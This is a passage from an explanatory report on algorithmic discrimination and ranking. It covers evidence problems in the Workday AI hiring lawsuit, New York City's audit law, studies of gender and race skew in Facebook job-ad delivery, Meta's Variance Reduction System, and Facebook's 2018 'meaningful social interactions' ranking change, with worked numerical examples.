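The plaintiffs can answer that some questions have the same answer for everyone, such as whether Candidate Skills Match gives older applicants lower labels than younger applicants with similar skills. In 2025, Lin accepted that people can sue together even if the effects on them differ between employers. But that was under the easier preliminary test, and now that the parties have exchanged evidence, the plaintiffs have to use it to support their allegations.

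Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of people in the collective, "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them. The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. If those numbers are right, fewer than one in five of these employers used the features, so a rejection through Workday is weak evidence that its AI scored the applicant.

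Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both kinds of employer. That comparison is much less persuasive, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections have mostly been rejected, and most applications fail with or without AI. The software could lower an older applicant's chance of an interview from 4% to 2%, and both kinds of employer would still reject that person almost every time. Detecting the difference would require success rates for a large number of applicants, including people under 40.

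### Who holds the evidence

Applicants usually see their rejection but not their score, the cut-off or other applicants' results, so they may have been scored even if they have no evidence of it. In 2025, Workday confirmed that it could look up a person's Candidate Skills Match result if the employer consented. The plaintiffs need to get these results for large numbers of people and link them to age, race, sex and disability.

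The plaintiffs have had little success in getting applicant data. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday's contract gives each customer ownership of its data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The contract allows Workday to release data under a court order, but Beeler held that this did not give Workday legal control over it. The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed outside parties, some of which told them to get the data from Workday instead. Beeler encouraged everyone involved to cooperate.

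Beeler also ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias tests, because the company's lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The law firm Houston Harbaugh quotes Workday as saying that only people who needed the tests for legal advice had access to them. Workday tells the public that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. Workday may be right about what the tests show, but neither applicants nor the plaintiffs' experts can check.

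Privilege has a reasonable purpose here, because a company that expects its opponents to read every unfavourable result may decide not to test at all. But with privilege, a company can also use a test to reassure customers without giving an applicant any evidence. Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, advise companies to run bias tests under lawyers' direction for this reason.

The plaintiffs did win access to the workforce reports that Workday submits to the government. Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring, so Beeler considered the reports relevant to what the company knew about possible disparities. They are a poor substitute for applicants' scores, because the make-up of a workforce also depends on who applies, accepts an offer and stays.

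Even complete scores would not settle the age claim if nobody had recorded the applicants' ages. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained did not include it, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation. In 2025, Lin suggested using graduation years and work histories to estimate who was over 40, at least for sending out notices. A court could also use these details to detect age discrimination, although software might use them to discriminate.

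Such estimates make a disparity look smaller than it is. If 50% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones pass, the true gap is ten points. If the two groups are the same size and the estimates put a random 10% of each in the wrong group, the apparent pass rates are 49% and 41%, a gap of eight points. Some older applicants also leave graduation dates off their résumés to avoid discrimination, which makes them harder to classify.

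The plaintiffs' lawyers are responsible for some of the missing evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) found strong signs that the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received Workday's customer list in October 2025 but by January had not subpoenaed any outside party. Still, few rejected applicants could afford even an investigation this slow. Reuters reports that, according to experts, there are few such lawsuits partly because applicants don't know when employers use AI.

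### New York City's audit law

Mandatory audits could produce some of this evidence without a lawsuit. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The employer must publish a summary with the impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

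The law requires employers to publish the ratios but does not set a minimum, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 can comply. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would not have tested those claims in the Workday case. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. An employer can often rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, and pooling can hide disparities in particular jobs, as it did at pymetrics.

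A bigger weakness is the definition of a covered tool. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, so a company that treats a match label as one factor among several can conclude that the law doesn't apply, even if applicants with low labels rarely get an interview.

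For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 of them, or about 5%, and notices to applicants for 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit might not use a covered tool. They call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools are fair, but employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not cover them.

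The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls did not reach the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

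Two complaints in a city of more than eight million people are weak evidence of how well employers comply. An applicant who never received a notice may not know they have grounds to complain, so a system based on complaints is likely to miss employers that ignore the law. The audits might work better if the city kept a register of tools in use and inspected employers itself.

### The law elsewhere

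The EEOC backed Mobley earlier in the case, but an April 2025 executive order made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies. The order does not stop private lawsuits, and the California claims against Workday rest on state law.

States have added their own rules. Since October 2025, California's regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, and have made anti-bias testing relevant to an employer's defense against a claim. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, and has required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it in employment decisions. California's record-keeping rule should make discrimination easier to prove, though applicants may still need a court order to see the records.

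The European Union's AI Act goes further. It classifies recruitment software as high-risk and requires providers to manage risks, check their training data, build in logging and design the software for human oversight. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them for hiring systems until 2 December 2027.

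## Job adverts that Facebook's feed shows to men or to women

Impact ratios compare only people who applied for a job, so a hiring tool can pass an audit even if most of the women who might have applied never saw the advert. Facebook's software chooses which users see an employer's advert. Since 2019, researchers have found that it can show a job advert mostly to men or mostly to women when the employer asked for neither.

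### How the auction picks an audience

An employer who advertises on Facebook writes the text, picks an image, sets a budget and describes an audience, such as all adults in North Carolina. Facebook then chooses who within that audience sees the advert. Whenever a user's feed has room for an advert, the company runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

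total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, for example, click on the advert. The advert with the highest total value wins. Most advertisers set only a budget and leave the bidding to Facebook.

Suppose an employer targets men and women equally and bids $2 per click. Facebook correctly predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women would click. If we ignore the quality score, the advert is worth 6 cents in an auction for a man's attention and 4 cents in one for a woman's. For both sexes, the best rival advert is worth 3 cents in 10% of auctions, 5 cents in 60% and 7 cents in 30%. The results below are for 1,000 men and 1,000 women who each open the app once.

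| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the advert | 6 cents | 4 cents |
| Auctions won, out of 1,000 | 700 | 100 |
| People who would click if they saw it | 30 | 20 |
| Those among them who see it | 21 | 2 |

Men are 1.5 times as likely as women to click on the advert but seven times as likely to see it. The audience is 87.5% male because each auction has only one winner, and a difference of two cents is enough to change the winner in 60% of auctions.

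Prices alone can have the same effect. Suppose Facebook predicts a 3% click rate for both sexes, but other advertisers pay more to reach women, so the best competing adverts in women's auctions are worth 5, 7 and 9 cents. The advert again reaches 700 men and 100 women.

### The first experiments on delivery

For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts to see whether this happens in practice. To compare adverts with different content, they ran them at the same time with the same budget and target audience, so competition from other advertisers affected every advert equally.

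The researchers first ran one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50 to test whether the budget affected who saw it. The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest. This fits the theory that women cost more to reach, so advertisers with small budgets lose more of the auctions to show them adverts.

The content of the advert mattered far more. Two adverts both targeted all adults, but the one about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male, and the one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female. Most of the difference came from the adverts' images.

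The researchers then advertised 11 kinds of job, with links to real listings. They ran each advert with five images, four showing people of different race and sex and one showing nobody. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier adverts and 75% Black for taxi driver adverts. Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an advert, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from location. They built their target audience from North Carolina voter records, with white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others.

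The target list was balanced between men and women, but the people who were online may not have been. The evidence of skew is therefore the difference between one job's audience and another's, not how far either is from 50%.

The researchers tested whether users' reactions caused the skew by making some stereotypically masculine and feminine images 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the picture. When the adverts targeted all US users, the audience was about 60% male for the invisible masculine images and about 45% male for the feminine ones. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would respond.

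Ali and colleagues warn that their results come from their own adverts and may not hold for every lumberjack advert. Facebook could also reply that more men than women may be qualified to work as lumberjacks, and that an employer may legitimately want to reach qualified people.

### Pairs of jobs with similar requirements

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested that reply in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They advertised pairs of real vacancies that required similar qualifications but were at employers or in industries with different proportions of women.

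| Job | Vacancy where men are more common | Vacancy where women are more common |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of sales jobs at car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of sales jobs in jewellery shops) |

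Someone who can deliver pizza can presumably deliver groceries. If Facebook shows adverts for these two jobs to different mixes of men and women when both adverts have the same target audience, qualifications are unlikely to be the reason.

The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. On Facebook, the difference between the two audiences was statistically significant in all nine runs, and women saw relatively more of the adverts for employers or industries where women were already more common. On LinkedIn, the difference was barely significant in one run and not significant in the other eight.

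The LinkedIn result suggests that a company can deliver job adverts without a large skew, but the test could have missed a small one. In one run, women accounted for 54% of views of the Instacart advert and 49% of views of the Domino's advert, counting only views from places where the researchers could infer sex. With about 450 such views per advert, that five-point gap is too small to distinguish from chance.

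These adverts used a setting under which Facebook looks for people likely to take an action such as applying. Most employers would probably choose it, and Facebook could argue that this makes the employers responsible for the skew. Imana and colleagues therefore repeated the Facebook runs with the "reach" setting, under which Facebook tries only to get as many viewers as possible. The gaps narrowed but remained significant in seven of the nine runs, so at least some of the skew came from Facebook's own choices.

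### The defence that the system follows clicks

Even though the two jobs require similar qualifications, women may be more likely to click on an advert for Instacart than on one for Domino's, and the paired adverts cannot rule this out. A system that predicts clicks well saves employers money and spares users adverts they would ignore. Few people would object if it showed adverts for cosmetics mostly to women, and Ali and colleagues do not claim that skew is wrong in itself.

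The system does not rely only on clicks on a particular advert. When Ali and colleagues swapped the images on the bodybuilding and cosmetics adverts after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women who saw each advert reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked. They also cite an experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker, in which adverts about careers in science and technology reached more men than women, although women who saw them clicked more often. That may be because adverts cost more to show to women. Facebook can still say that its predictions reflect how people responded to similar adverts in the past. This is a weaker defence, because a user who never sees an advert cannot prove the prediction wrong by clicking on it.

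Even accurate predictions can be unfair to individuals. In the worked example, 18 of the 20 women who would have clicked on the advert never saw it, compared with nine of the 30 men. Those women were not shown it because other women were less interested. Real predictions also use information about the individual, so Facebook would probably find more of the interested women than this, but it would still miss some for the same reason.

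Discrimination law often rejects this kind of reasoning. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that an employer could not make women pay more into a pension scheme because women live longer on average. The generalisation was true of women as a group but not of every woman. That employer had an explicit rule about sex, whereas Facebook's predictions may rely on proxy variables, so a disparate-impact claim would probably fit better. Facebook would then have to justify the unequal effect. The law allows employers to prefer one sex when the work requires it, but whether someone tends to click on adverts does not affect whether they are qualified to drive a van.

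It is less clear whom an American applicant could sue. Imana and colleagues note that Title VII may not cover advertising platforms, much as Workday argued that the employment laws did not cover a software vendor. Another US law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects internet companies from liability for what other people publish on their sites. Facebook relied on it in an earlier lawsuit, saying that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads." Ali and colleagues call this misleading, because they targeted their own adverts at everyone and Facebook chose who saw them.

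### Meta's method for balancing an audience

In 2019, Facebook settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode. The agreement did not address delivery, in which Facebook chooses who in the target audience sees an advert. It may even have made delivery more important, because a broader target audience gives Facebook more people to choose from.

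A second settlement, in 2022, resolved the US Department of Justice's accusation that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had discriminated in the delivery of housing adverts. Meta agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. The company introduced it for housing adverts in 2023 and later extended it to employment and credit adverts, according to *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), although the settlement did not require the extension.

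The system compares two audiences. A group's *eligible share* is its share of all the adverts that people in the target audience saw on Meta's platforms over the previous 30 days. Its *delivered share* is its share of the views of this particular advert. The difference is

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|,

added up over the groups. If men and women in the worked example each have an eligible share of 50%, the variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.875| + |0.5 − 0.125|) = 37.5%. For housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, the settlement requires a variance by sex of no more than 10% in 91.7% of adverts. With equal eligible shares, that means an audience between 40% and 60% male. The variance by race has to meet the same limit in 81% of adverts. Meta knows users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

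While an advert runs, Meta repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the bids for particular users. In the example, it could raise the employer's bid for women from $2 to $3. The advert would then be worth 6 cents in every auction and reach 700 women as well as 700 men. Or it could lower the bid for men to $1.33. The advert would then be worth 4 cents in every auction and reach 100 men and 100 women. The variance is zero either way, but with the second method 600 fewer men see the advert and no more women do.

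The software that adjusts the bids uses a summary of the user's data and the latest measurement of variance, but it does not receive any user's sex or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as if it had used those characteristics directly. This may cause legal trouble for the extension to job adverts, because the Justice Department, in its 2026 opinion on Title VII, objects even to neutral-looking steps if their purpose is to alter racial balance.

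### Tests of the method

In their 2025 study, Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical adverts. They labelled one advert in each pair as housing, which switches the system on, and left the other unlabelled. Meta does not allow unlabelled housing adverts, so they used adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

In all 18 pairs used to test variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the adverts run with the system. This may make those adverts look closer to the target than they were. Still, the system clearly brought the audiences of very different adverts closer together. The result for sex is weak evidence of the system's effect, because the variance was already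 below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without it.

The researchers chose the hair-product advert because they expected Facebook to show it mostly to Black women. Results were much weaker when they labelled it as a job or credit advert.

| Label on the hair-product advert | Black users' share of views |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

This is the most direct evidence on how the system handles job adverts, but it comes from only three runs of one advert, which wasn't for a job, and it measures race but not sex. It still suggests that Meta applies the system less strictly where it has no legal duty to meet a target.

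On average, switching the system on also reduced the number of people an advert reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of the six comparisons that used the hair-product advert, both groups saw it less.

Imana and colleagues found that they could reach more people in every group, for the same total budget, by running separate, equally funded campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. An employer could not easily do the same, because Meta does not let advertisers target job adverts by sex. Meta could do it for them, but it would be using race and sex openly, which carries a greater legal risk than adjusting bids without using either.

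The settlement also has loopholes. It counts views rather than people, so an advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. It also gives every advert above the minimum size equal weight. Among about 33,000 political adverts that Imana and colleagues examined, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. The settlement allows 19% of adverts to miss the 10% limit for race, so Meta could exempt its largest advertisers and still comply, though the researchers do not show that it does. The outside reviewer, a consulting firm that Meta pays, would have difficulty noticing other problems because it recalculates the results from Meta's figures and runs no test adverts.

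### The Dutch and French decisions

In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness ran test job adverts on Facebook and complained to regulators in the Netherlands and France. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing adverts for "typically female professions" mainly to women. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the institute thought Meta should have monitored the algorithm and adjusted it to prevent this. The institute found prohibited *indirect discrimination*, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

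France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Global Witness brought the case with two French women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The watchdog reportedly found that Facebook showed adverts for mechanics almost exclusively to men and adverts for preschool teachers mainly to women. It recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to outline how it would do so, according to Kumararajah's *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*.

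Both bodies applied discrimination law to Meta itself, but whether US law can be applied this way remains uncertain. They also found that a company can be at fault even if its software only learns existing patterns. Under the Dutch institute's reasoning, Meta had a duty to check the results.

Meta rejected the French decision in early November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). It had earlier told Global Witness that it restricts how advertisers can target job adverts and does not let them target by gender (Global Witness, *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm*). But Ali and colleagues had not targeted their lumber adverts by gender, and Facebook still showed the adverts to an audience that was 90% male.

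## Facebook's 2018 change to reward "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook ranks ordinary posts much as it ranks adverts, by predicting how each user will respond, except that ordinary posts have no advertiser's bid. In January 2018 the company changed which responses counted most, to encourage "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), meaning comments, reactions and other exchanges between people, especially friends and family. Outsiders know an unusual amount about this change because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed many internal documents in 2021.

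### Why Facebook changed its ranking

Facebook presented the change as good for its users. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reported that they would see more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, said the aim was for people to connect more with each other and spend less time "consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with others. He said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

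Facebook also had a business reason for the change. Hagey and Horwitz write in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal report, that comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. They never established the cause, but suspected that professionally made video was crowding out posts by ordinary people. The two reasons are compatible because, as an employee said in an internal training video, people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

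Facebook chose the new goal in November 2017 and put together the first version of the formula in just over a month, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report (Metz, 2021).

### How many points each interaction earned

The formula gave points for each interaction that a post set off. Metz reports these values for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
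| Reaction emoji ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that some replies to invitations earned 5 points and others 30. A comment was "significant" if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. "You are a complete idiot" would qualify, but "Congratulations to you both" would not, because it has only four words.

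Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were. Metz gives this number as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

To set the weights, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how feedback affected the number of original posts people wrote. The weights reflected both what people value and what keeps them posting, which can differ. Many respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a sentence added earned the full 30 points.

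Suppose one person posts a holiday photo and another posts an angry rant about a local politician, and 1,000 of each person's friends see the post.

| | Holiday photo | Rant |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 | 20 |
| Reaction emojis | 10 | 20 |
| Significant comments | 4 | 15 |
| Reshares without text | 0 | 5 |
| Total interactions | 114 | 60 |
| Points | 100 + 50 + 120 + 0 = 270 | 20 + 100 + 450 + 25 = 595 |

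The rant gets more than twice as many points as the photo, even though the photo gets nearly twice as many interactions. Three-quarters of the rant's points come from comments, which are worth 30 points each whether they continue a friendly conversation or a quarrel. When Facebook predicts these interactions and ranks posts by their expected total points, it places the rant higher.

The adjustment for closeness could prevent this. If the people arguing under the rant were all strangers to each other, its score would fall to about 179 (0.3 × 595), well below the photo's. A formula that favours friends should also give little reach to publishers and politicians, who are not friends with most users.

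They could get around this through reshares. According to an internal document quoted in *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026), a public page could earn points by "posting content that you might reshare for your friends to engage on". Facebook called the interactions it predicted would follow a reshare *downstream MSI*. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of resharing each of two articles, one about gardening and one about race. If she reshares the gardening article, her friends will give it 20 likes and one significant comment, worth 50 points in total. If she reshares the article about race, they will give it 20 reactions and ten significant comments, worth 400. Their comments count in full because they know each other. With a 2% chance of a reshare, the expected downstream score is 1 point for the gardening article and 8 for the article about race.

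### What Facebook's researchers found

By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. They also say that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 internal review that found people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

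A research memo from November 2018 gave one possible reason. Links to the online publisher BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts containing them drew more negative comments. The same pattern appeared in a check of 13 other popular publishers and websites. Other researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

The angry reaction caused particular concern. In 2017, before the wider change, Facebook had given each of its five new emoji reactions five times the weight of a like, on the theory that choosing an emoji showed a stronger response. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post report by Merrill and Oremus (2021). The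 signal was also ambiguous. Zuckerberg had publicly encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, but the algorithm then showed them more of it.

Some critics think the newspapers made too much of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline singled out one emoji when Facebook had raised the weight of all five. Reason points out that users clicked "love" about 25 times as often as "angry", 11 billion times a week compared with 429 million. Users also clicked "like" 63 billion times a week. At five points per emoji, anger would account for less than 2% of the points from these three buttons.

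This shows that anger did not dominate Facebook as a whole. But Facebook ranks each post against the others in a person's feed, and angry reactions were concentrated on the posts that its integrity staff were trying to restrain. A small share of all points could therefore still decide which political posts people saw. Comments probably mattered more, since a significant comment counted as much as six angry reactions.

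High scores also weakened other safeguards. Facebook could halve the score of a suspect post, which would usually push it far down the feed. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high would stay at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

### How publishers and parties adapted

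The weights affect which posts people see and which posts get written, because people who want an audience learn what attracts one. Under what economists call Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. Comments may have been a fair sign of a worthwhile conversation when nobody gained much by provoking them.

In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the change. One BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its articles about animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

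He had a commercial interest in saying so, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. Being provocative did not protect every publisher, as traffic to Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, fell by 46%.

Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had shifted from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team attributed the shift to the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

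At the worked example's scores of 270 points for a positive post and 595 for a negative one, a party that posts equal numbers of each would average about 433 points per post. Making 80% of its posts negative would raise the average to 530, an increase of more than a fifth, which could be a strong incentive to switch. But places near the top of a feed are limited, so if every party makes the same switch, none gains on its rivals, and a party that switches back on its own loses reach. This may be why Spanish parties said they felt "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning".

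The politicians' account is plausible, although they have an obvious motive to blame an algorithm for their own attacks and were negative long before 2018. Facebook found that negative comments went with more clicks, and similar complaints came from countries with very different politics. A rise in hostility after the change would be weaker evidence. Hagey and Horwitz cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but that period began in autumn 2017, before the change, with clashes over Catalan independence.

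### The corrections of 2018 to 2021

Merrill and Oremus trace how Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction.

| Period | "Angry", in likes | "Love" and "sad", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, until September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In July 2019, staff had proposed treating the emojis differently, but managers dropped a plan to do so worldwide. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution" had prevailed. The caution had some basis, as employees pointed out that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. The company also faced accusations of political bias. Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former digital strategist, said that "healthy" was a cover word for showing fewer conservative and pro-Trump videos.

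After the angry emoji's weight reached zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, with no drop in their activity. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for these effects. Facebook made other changes at about the same time, such as no longer counting comments of a single character, so the new weight may not have caused all of the improvement. It also could not have removed the whole incentive. If all 20 reactions to the rant in the worked example were angry, a weight of zero would lower its score from 595 to 495, still far above the photo's 270.

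Changing how Facebook treated reshares affected a larger part of the formula. In early tests, false content spread less when Facebook reduced the weight of downstream MSI for civic and health posts, and the company made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

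Hagey and Horwitz present this as resistance to a needed fix. The memo is one employee's record of a meeting, but it includes a specific condition, that Facebook would accept a less harmful ranking only if the proxy objective hardly declined. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

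Facebook denied it had been careless. A spokeswoman told Metz that the change drew on a "significant amount of internal and external research", and that Facebook had tested three versions on some of its users before launch. But a test on a small share of users over a few weeks would probably have missed how publishers and parties would adapt, because they had little reason to change their posts until the formula applied to most of their audience.

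The company also rejected the larger charge that it had divided society. It told Fox Business (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*) that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades, "long before platforms like Facebook even existed". That is a good reply to anyone who blames Facebook for political division itself, but the 2018 change could still have made existing divisions worse.

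### How far the documents can be trusted

Some of the leaked documents report measurements, and others each give one employee's opinion. Gizmodo, which published many of them, describes a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" The presentation argued that ranking encourages people to accept friends they hardly care about, because the software will hide those friends' dull posts, and that this discourages personal sharing. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

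The strongest evidence is the measurements of what appeared in feeds. Facebook could change a weight for some users and compare their feeds with everyone else's, and staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm when reporting it to their employer. But the public has only the documents that Haugen took and that journalists chose to report. Even a complete set would mostly describe behaviour on Facebook, and researchers need evidence about people's attitudes to find out whether the 2018 change made them more extreme or more hostile.

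### A model of the feedback loop

Germano and colleagues offer a theory of how the change could have done this, and some survey evidence that it did. In their model, people and news items both lie on a line of opinion, with most of them near the truth in the middle. Each user clicks on an item, and is more likely to choose one that ranks high. Some users then *highlight* the item, which stands for liking or sharing it. A click adds 1 to the item's popularity, and a highlight adds η (eta) more. The algorithm ranks items by popularity, so each person's choices affect what the next person sees. Germano and colleagues treat the 2018 change as an increase in η.

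People highlight only items close to their own view, and those with extreme views do so more often. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that someone is the kind of person who highlights is

P(active) = 1 − e^(−z²/2),

where z is the person's distance from the centre in standard deviations. This gives about 12% at half a standard deviation, 39% at one and 86% at two. After many rounds, the clicks on items at a position y are roughly proportional to

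(1 + η · μ(y)) · f(y),

where f(y) is how common such items are and μ(y) is the number of highlights they get per click.

Suppose that moderate and extreme items are equally common, and that 2% of readers highlight a moderate item while 10% highlight an extreme one. If highlights count for nothing (η = 0), both kinds get the same traffic. With η = 5, the extreme item gets 36% more traffic than the moderate one (1.5 to 1.1), and with η = 30 it gets two and a half times as much (4 to 1.6). The gap grows even though readers have not changed their minds and nobody has set out to promote extremism. In one of the researchers' simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6.

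The result reverses if moderates highlight items as readily as everyone else. Most people are near the middle, so their highlights then push accurate items up, and a larger η brings readers closer to the truth. Germano and colleagues cite a study of over 10 million American Facebook users, which found that people at the political extremes did much of the sharing of political and world news, but not of sport or entertainment. If that pattern holds, the same weight could be harmless for holiday photos but harmful for politics, which supports Facebook's decision to treat civic posts separately.

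The model also assumes that the truth lies near the middle of public opinion. When most people are wrong, an item far from the centre may be the accurate one, and the researchers acknowledge that their results may then change. The model may also understate the problem, because it keeps the supply of news items fixed and so leaves out changes like the Polish party's shift towards writing more attacks.

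Germano and colleagues propose taxing a platform for each highlight to reduce its gain from a high η. Unlike a rule against misinformation, the tax would not require officials to decide what is true. But a flat tax would also apply to likes for holiday photos, where the model finds no harm, so they suggest that a more refined version could cover only subjects such as politics or health.

### Survey evidence from Italy and the United States

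To test the theory, Germano and colleagues looked at whether people exposed to the change became more extreme than people who were not. They compared how each group's answers shifted after January 2018, which removes trends that affected everyone equally.

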